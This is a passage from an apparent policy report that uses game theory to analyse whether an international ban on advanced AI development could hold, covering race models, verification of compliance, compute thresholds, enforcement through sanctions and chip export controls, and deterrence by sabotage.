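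Parties with the same payoffs and the same patience may therefore choose differently if they disagree about the danger. A developer that puts the danger at 10 per cent expects 4.1 from cheating and breaks the ban, while one that puts it at 40 per cent expects 1.9 and keeps it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, which Aarne and Petrie cite, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie expect the risk in an uncoordinated race to be higher, but an estimate of 5 or even 10 per cent would not deter cheating in this example. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

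Fear of disaster also restrains a party only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely. In the example, the rival is complying, so the danger arises only if the developer cheats. If the developer instead expects its rival to build the system anyway, at the same risk, disaster is equally likely whatever the developer does, and fear gives it no reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a formal model of the race. In the model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between moving and waiting, so even a very large one would not deter the racers, contrary to what many people think. Fear can therefore help to keep a ban that the parties already trust but do little to start one that they expect to fail.

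The payoffs and probabilities in this example are invented, and only the relationships between them apply to real developers. The two parties are identical, although real ones differ in strength and each developer has a government with its own aims. Cheating is always discovered after a fixed time, with no false alarms, and nobody can cheat only a little. The payoff when both race includes no disaster, and adding one would make the threat of a race more frightening and so help the ban. On the other hand, the example holds constant the chance that a cheat wins outright, which a longer detection lag would probably raise.

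### What rivals know about each other

In the games so far, a developer either complies or races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each team choose how much safety to give up to win. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus *s*, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its *s*, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

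A high *μ* means ability counts for more than risk-taking. The table shows how the chance of disaster at *μ* = 2, calculated from their formulas, depends on what the teams know.

| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

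More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. More surprisingly, so does knowing the other teams' abilities. When every team knows all the abilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes almost no precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Teams that do not know who is ahead choose their precautions for an average race instead of a close one.

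Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when enmity between teams is low and ability matters little. In that case, a race where every team knows all the teams' abilities can be safer than one where each team knows only its own. The race is still safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

This complicates a ban because inspections that show whether a rival is complying may also show how close behind it is. But the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about knowledge by letting two firms change speed at any time.

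In their model, safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady rate. When the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or "pace" themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold. If the risk is low, both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, a situation called deadlock. At intermediate risk, both earn more by pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium (neither firm can do better by changing its behavior alone), as in the stag hunt. At high risk, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains from at least a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows.

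One example shows how small an incentive may keep a race going at intermediate risk. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448, so it prefers to race even though the difference is only 1.5 per cent.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its progress for a fixed time, as companies do when they use a new model internally before releasing it. Pacing never lasts when the risk is low and always lasts when it is high enough. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short, because a firm that cheats builds a lead during the delay that its rival cannot close. So knowing about a rival's progress can make restraint easier if the firms can still respond to it. In a last sprint they no longer can, so the result of Armstrong and colleagues is more relevant.

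The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. Two companies may therefore be in deadlock, with both preferring no ban, even though a ban would benefit almost everyone else. Their governments would then have a reason to impose one.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives the race by modelling the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that serves their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent.

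Two incentives cause the difference. Each laboratory wants the commercial prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk, although its share is 65 per cent when averaged over the order in which the two incentives are removed. If all laboratories published every finding immediately, so that none could get ahead, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow down too, but not to the same pace.

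The figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed. The model therefore cannot show that real laboratories would race that fast, but it does show that if they did, most of the incentive would have to come from the wish to win rather than from neglect of the shared danger.

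### Is it rational to race?

Advocates of racing think that the real contest between the United States and China resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It has four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
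2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The security and prosperity of other states depend on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival state is already racing or is likely to start.

On this view, a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Advocates of racing also argue that a faster race brings the benefits of AGI sooner, and that it need not make AGI more dangerous, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use in their work.

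Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not dispute that AGI may come soon or that it matters who controls it. They first argue that even if researchers learned to make AGI do what its developers intend, someone could still misuse it, and a state that feared losing the race could start a preventive war. Racing also makes safety research harder. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if the developer will not stop when a model fails them. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Both sides then lose more by racing, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

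They next question whether a state that raced alone would gain a decisive advantage. It might need a lead of many generations of AI to dominate the others, and rivals could prevent this by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the state might lose control of it and gain no advantage. For these reasons they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint. Racing has the same value as restraint if the rival holds back, and a value of 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

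In the last and decisive step, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could reduce the risks of AI and of war. This makes the game a stag hunt. But the cooperation they have in mind includes verification and enforcement, so they already assume some of what a ban would need to work. They also warn that only the order of their numbers matters, not the size. The argument shows that a good agreement would be worth keeping, but not that the parties can reach one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

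Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied in July 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. This evidence is now dated. In June 2026 an American order cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, which looks more like what a state in a race would do. Their other argument, which does not depend on the date, is that a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, so the belief that a race is inevitable can help cause one. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, though their own payoffs imply that it should race too.

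Most of this dispute is empirical. Time will show whether AGI is near. Whether it would bring a decisive advantage is also a question of fact, but the only direct test would be to build it. Until then, governments can study how quickly laggards catch up and how well companies protect their models from theft. They can also look for signs of a race in a rival's budgets, data centres and export rules, keeping in mind that the rival is watching theirs.

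The premise about security is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how bad living under a rival's dominance would be compared with a catastrophe that spares nobody. Aarne and Petrie treat the two as equally bad in their model, but admit that states would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. A state with that preference has less to lose from a race it might not win, which can make breaking the ban more tempting.

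## Detecting a breach

The longer a breach can stay secret, the more patient the parties must be for a ban to hold. How long a secret effort to build self-improving AI could stay hidden depends on how much the American and Chinese governments can see of each other's AI industries and how much they are willing to show.

### What outsiders can observe

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

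Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. But even 1 per cent of the total is about 200,000 chips, and the training run in the earlier FLOP example needed only 10,000 for 100 days.

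Large data centres use a lot of electricity and have distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Developing frontier AI also takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many builders, technicians and suppliers who could also notice a breach. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to track.

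### What stays hidden

Better algorithms can come from very small experiments. Scher cites research showing that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came from work done on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test which ones work at scale.

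A cheat could also avoid detection by spreading its chips across many sites. Companies train their largest models in a few big data centres because this is cheaper and faster, but a state trying to hide a breach might accept the extra cost of linking many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

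Other breaches don't require a secret facility. A developer can give an existing model new abilities by training it further, often with less compute than the original training took, and can do so in a declared data centre alongside permitted work. It can also secretly use a finished model for its own research. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products would miss this use, and that its effects on the outside world might take a long time to appear. This is the breach that matters most in the running example, where a company using its models to design their successors might look from outside as if it were only serving customers.

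Scher and Thiergart consider how well inspection would work against a state that spends billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project and perhaps billions more on deceiving the inspectors. It would have the skills of the best intelligence agencies and could take its own chips apart. They want measures that make cheating many times harder for such a state, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A 100-day run would then take over 27 years. Weaker measures may still help when combined.

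They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. They think a search might work only if the sites of concern held more than about 50,000 chips. Data centres might also be hidden underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images could reveal a cluster on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues note that a state attempting this might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres, whose staff could then reveal the project.

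### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose that each party declare its large clusters and what it does with them. Inspectors must then establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

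**Security features in the chips.** Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of how the chip produced each model, and might block forbidden work. A state could evade these controls by tampering with its chips or planting a weakness during manufacture. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand such attacks. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, likewise assumes that current AI chips are probably not secure against states. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

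**Network taps** are separate devices that could copy a random sample of the data that chips send one another, so that inspectors could check whether it matches the declared work. A cheat might encrypt the traffic or send it along a route without a tap. Engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips for taps to capture all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead, which needs fewer devices but gives a less direct view of what happens inside.

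**Physical sensors.** Meters could record the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would also repeat random parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. If the chips used much more power than the declared work needed, they were probably doing something else as well. A cheat could forge its training records or hide inside the margin of error. If inspectors could account for the work of a 50,000-chip data centre only to within 5 per cent, they could miss the work of 2,500 chips, which could do about nine tenths of the computation in the example training run within a year. Engineers could add sensors to existing chips, but they still have to develop the trusted computers and reliable tests for forged records.

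**Whistleblower programmes.** Employees could see part of what their employer has declared and tell inspectors if it is false. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government cannot easily keep potential whistleblowers away from them. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The obvious way to evade such a programme is to use a small team of loyal, closely watched people. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work.

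Interviews may expose a breach even when staff don't want to reveal it, because their answers may contradict one another. But staff can rehearse their answers, and existing lie detectors are unreliable. Interviews need little preparation, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to conduct them. That treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, although Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

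**National intelligence.** Spies and intercepted messages may reveal a breach without the other side's cooperation. The target can respond with counterintelligence, and an agency may be unable to share its evidence without exposing a source. This kind of monitoring already exists, and smaller countries could rely to some extent on the United States and China watching each other.

Several layers of detection can work better than one. If three independent layers each had a 30 per cent chance per year of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 66 per cent chance. But the three layers that depend on people are not fully independent, since the same small, loyal team could evade all of them.

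Until the technical layers are secure, a ban would depend mainly on people, and automated AI research would reduce the number of people who know what a company is doing. A successful breach would weaken the most readily available methods of detection. Construction workers, maintenance staff and senior managers might still know something. Scher adds that AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although closely monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

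### How a compute threshold loses force

A compute threshold helps inspectors only while the forbidden capability needs a lot of compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold fall takes

ln 10 / ln *g* years

which is about 2.1 years at *g* = 3 and 1.3 years at *g* = 6.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, meaning it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and another group of colleagues, gave higher but broadly consistent estimates.

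Suppose a forbidden capability at first takes 100 days to develop on 10,000 chips, about the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find. The table shows how many of the same chips a developer would need for a 100-day run in later years.

| | Compute needed falls 1.8 times a year | Falls 3 times a year | Falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After 1 year | 5,600 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
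| After 2 years | 3,100 | 1,100 | 280 |
| After 3 years | 1,700 | 370 | 46 |
| After 4 years | 950 | 120 | 8 |

Even at the slowest rate, the cluster soon becomes too small for satellites to find reliably. At the fastest rate, it is about the size that Scher considers effectively undetectable after four years. Faster chips or a longer training run would shrink the cluster further.

The real decline may be slower for a cheat. Scher cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training, so a rate measured on large models may not apply to a small secret project. A ban might also slow research. Scher guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

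The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but they would then have to monitor many more chip owners, most of them doing harmless work. Koopmanschap and Barten find that lowering the threshold affects some kinds of monitoring more than others. Inspectors can still watch a chip already under their control, however low the threshold falls. The search for hidden chips fails first, so the parties have good reason to register existing chips early, while a dangerous project still needs thousands of them.

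Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a capability out of reach forever. It can delay the capability while governments prepare defences, and limits on chip production or large research experiments could extend the delay. Delay is more useful against dangers that can be defended against, such as cyberattacks, than against those with no known remedy.

### When inspection exposes too much

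More intrusive inspections would detect breaches sooner, but states often refuse them even when they don't plan to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may arm secretly and another monitors it.

Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and that success is worth 10 units to the cheat. The cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 5 units, if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, because success reveals the breach. Leaving aside discounting and the cost of the programme, inspectors need at least an 11 per cent chance of catching the cheat in each period to deter it. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, they need 43 per cent. An agreement on a technology that can advance quickly therefore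 requires closer monitoring.

Inspectors looking for cheating may also learn things that would help their government in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, their government may prefer to exploit that advantage instead of keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. Without this danger, in the model, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could accept more monitoring.

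The two requirements conflicted in Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

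The negotiators of the INF missile treaty found a way to check compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides later agreed to more limited access. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

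AI can worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. After its inspectors studied an American missile, the Soviet Union would still have had to build one, but an inspector who left with a model's weights would have the capability itself. Checking for self-improving AI could therefore give a rival the system that the ban was meant to prevent.

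The locations of data centres are much less sensitive. An enemy could use a list of them to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Satellites can already find most of the largest data centres, so declaring them would reveal little. Secret military sites would be harder to declare. Governments could probably agree to list and count their chips well before they agreed to let anyone examine the models running on them.

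Technology may eventually allow inspectors to test a model without seeing its weights, much as the INF sensor checked missiles without revealing their design. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips, can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only a short result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on privacy technology. An AI system could also carry out a longer inspection and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. But both governments would have to trust the equipment, and if a rival could break its security, the inspection might leak the weights. Until that risk is much smaller, AI probably worsens the conflict between transparency and security when models are inspected.

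### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban can fail when nobody checks compliance. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with no inspectors and no routine checks. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that also developed vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik,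 the director of a Biopreparat institute, provided much firmer evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The programme had run for more than 14 years with the treaty in force before a senior insider exposed it. With the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of being caught after that long would deter only a party for which a payoff a year away is worth at least about 95 per cent of the same payoff today.

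Biopreparat shows the risk of relying too heavily on whistleblowers. The Soviet Union, a closed state, kept the programme secret even though it was many times larger than the teams behind today's frontier models. However, its scientists had no protected way to reach foreign inspectors. Advanced AI chips are also rarer than any equipment needed for biological weapons, so a secret AI project that needed thousands of them should be easier to find than Biopreparat was, though one that needed only a few dozen could be harder.

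The lack of checks may also have encouraged the cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that until he toured American sites in 1991, he believed the United States was running its own secret programme. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and could expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence laboratories.

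## Punishing a breach

Inspections will not deter a government that expects its rivals to do nothing when they catch it. A party tempted to build the forbidden system has to consider how likely the others are to discover the breach, how likely they are to punish it, and how much the punishment would hurt. The threat deters only if

(chance of discovery) × (chance of punishment after discovery) × (loss) > (gain from the breach)

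Suppose a breach is worth 10 units to a developer and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering it. If punishment always follows discovery, a loss of just over 12.5 units is enough to deter the breach. If punishment follows only one discovery in four, the loss must exceed 50 units. If the developer expects no punishment, better inspections will not deter it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong for a technology that might bring a decisive advantage, and might have to respond to fairly small deviations. They found few concrete proposals for such enforcement.

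### When punishing is worth the cost

Punishment can also harm the party that imposes it. A trade embargo cuts the punisher's own companies off from customers, and an attack may start a war. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would leave the punisher better off than overlooking the breach.

Suppose sanctions would restore a ban, but the violator would lose 30 units and the punisher 8. If the ban is worth only 5 to the punisher, it would rather overlook the breach. A violator that knows this can ignore the threat, even though sanctions would take away three times what it gained. If overlooking the breach would also encourage others to cheat, and the punisher would lose another 6 as a result, sanctions are worth 11 to it. That exceeds the 8 it would lose by imposing them, so the threat is credible. With several possible punishers, however, each may wait for another to impose the sanctions.

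The grim trigger in the earlier prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness. Two developers that race forever after a breach get 1 each per period, but could get 3 each by returning to mutual restraint. The injured developer therefore has a reason to forgive the breach, which makes cheating more attractive to its rival.

One remedy is a punishment that benefits the injured party. In the same game, the violator could comply for one period while the other developer races, and then both would return to restraint. The injured developer gets 5 in that period instead of 3, so it will want to carry out the punishment. The violator gets 5 from the breach and 0 during the punishment, instead of 3 in each period. It does better to comply if a payoff one period away is worth at least two thirds of the same payoff today. But under a real ban, this punishment would mean letting the injured party build the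 forbidden system, so compensation would have to take another form, such as money or chips.

Even a punishment that meets both conditions may come too late. Suppose the violator completes its self-improving AI, then uses it to replace most of the goods it can no longer import and to threaten cyberattacks on anyone who sanctions it. Under the same sanctions, the violator might now lose 6 units, less than the 10 it gained, and the punisher might lose 40. The threat of sanctions that was credible before the violator completed its AI would no longer be credible.

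The speed of a penalty can therefore matter as much as its severity. If a secret project needs 18 months, inspectors take nine to find it and governments take three to agree on a response, only six months remain for a penalty to work. An embargo on new chips might barely slow the project in that time, because it could keep using the chips it already has. Cutting off any computing power it rents would take effect at once.

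### Who can punish whom

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. The order is approximate, since losing a large market can hurt a company more than a minor act of sabotage.

| Response | Who could apply it to a company | Who could apply it to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Inspectors, employees, rivals, any government | Inspectors, other governments |
| Loss of market access | Any government in whose market it sells | Its trading partners |
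| Sanctions, such as frozen assets | Its own or foreign governments | Other governments, alone or through the UN |
| Denial of chips | Chip suppliers, cloud companies and the governments that regulate them | The few governments that control the supply chain |
| Sabotage | A foreign state | A rival state |
| Force | Its own police, or a foreign military | A rival military |

A company's own government is in the best position to punish a breach. It can fine the company under national AI law, withdraw its permits or send the police to close its data centres, with little risk of retaliation. Competitors can do much less. They can publicise the breach and refuse to do business with the violator, but breaking into its network would be a crime. If a government protects a company that breaks the ban, other governments have to treat the breach as that government's own.

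Punishing a powerful state is harder. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so neither is likely to face UN sanctions. Their trading partners could act without the UN, but few could avoid large losses. Publicizing a breach is easy and may be necessary to persuade other governments to join in, but it seldom does a state much harm by itself.

The parties also need mild responses for minor breaches. Nobody would believe a threat to go to war because a party declared a data centre late. Inspectors also sometimes make mistakes, and a wrongly accused party can recover more easily from temporarily losing access to chips than from a missile strike.

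### Export controls as a lever

Denying chips is the punishment most closely connected to AI, but a government can threaten to withhold only what the other side still receives.

Miller recalls in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that the United States outlawed sales of most advanced chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies still gained access to such chips by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, most of all in Malaysia, and by using others smuggled into China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that renting supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22 per cent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Some analysts thought that rented access could become a source of leverage if China came to depend on it, but Miller notes that the Trump administration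 did little to develop that leverage.

On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to close the rental channel. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, less than a tenth of the cluster in the earlier training example. Linked data centres count as one, so customers can't avoid the limit by dividing a large order among them.

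The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or stop. Those that do neither face fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist, Mint reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licensing rules.

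The US restrictions on China's access to AI chips did not punish a breach of a ban on AI capabilities, because no such ban existed. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) connects the restrictions to reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop smuggling and remote access. It adds that Trump often makes or carries out threats over technology before meetings with Beijing. The US did not tell China what conduct on AI would have spared it the restrictions, so they gave China no new reason to show restraint.

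The rule also left Washington with one fewer threat for enforcing a future ban. Before November, it could have threatened to cut China's computing power by about a quarter if Beijing broke the ban. If the rule works, China has already lost that computing power. Washington can still threaten to stop sales of the H200 chip. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* mentions two other kinds of access that remain: Chinese companies may still use data centres in the United States, and the new rule exempts systems that recommend content.

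Washington could instead offer to restore what it has taken away. In theory, promising to return a quarter of China's computing power if China complies with a ban gives it the same incentive as threatening to remove that quarter if it doesn't. Restrictions can also end quickly. The administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

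Access to Nvidia's chips loses value as a reward as China builds its own. NDTV Profit quotes Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong, who thinks Beijing wants to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years. That may be optimistic, since Miller expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Access would probably be a valuable reward for at least the next year or two.

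Rented access to chips would be a better reward than chips sold outright, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer the same day as a breach, while a seller cannot recall a chip. The November rule therefore restricted the kind of access that is easiest to make conditional on good behaviour.

China also has to believe that the United States would keep its side of the bargain. According to Mint, some of the chips that Chinese companies lose will probably go to American ones. These gains make the threat to deny chips credible because they reduce what the United States would lose by carrying it out, but they also give it a reason to continue after China has complied. Congress may also limit what a president can offer. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that three House committee chairmen want to put four measures, including a Remote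 Access Security Act, into the annual defence bill.

Denial also works only as well as it is enforced. According to an indictment described by Mint, an American officer who went to check a company's servers at a warehouse in South-East Asia saw dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Only eight such officers worked worldwide in 2025, though the number was due to reach 20 by the end of 2026. Chip suppliers can also help with enforcement. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require non-American companies that rent out AI computing power to use a tool that checks the location of their chips.

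China can also apply pressure by restricting exports of critical minerals. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for earlier chip controls, and suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later China extended the suspension until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The Chinese scholar Zhao Minghao, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, calls this keeping a "re-escalation switch".

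A suspended penalty preserves both the threat and the reward. The United States gets the minerals while the truce lasts and knows it would lose them if the truce ended. This leverage will also weaken if Trump is right that his country will have all the minerals it needs within ten months.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Chip controls may work too slowly against a project that is close to completion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to deter such projects with the threat of sabotage, which needs no treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the principle that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear response. Their argument concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks:

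1. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance endangers all the others. If it loses control of its AI, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Rivals can detect such a bid, for instance through espionage.
3. They can disrupt it fairly easily, with measures from covert interference in training to, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres.
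4. Each state expects this response, so none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. If the premises are true, MAIM meets both conditions for credible punishment. A state that fears for its survival will accept heavy losses to stop its rival, and successful sabotage before a breakout removes the gain from cheating. But a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may be unable to respond at all, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack if its weapons survive.

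*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and says it may arise by default. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases show that states sabotage projects they fear, but they are weak evidence of how two nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength would act. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States. North Korea also obtained nuclear weapons despite the cyberattacks.

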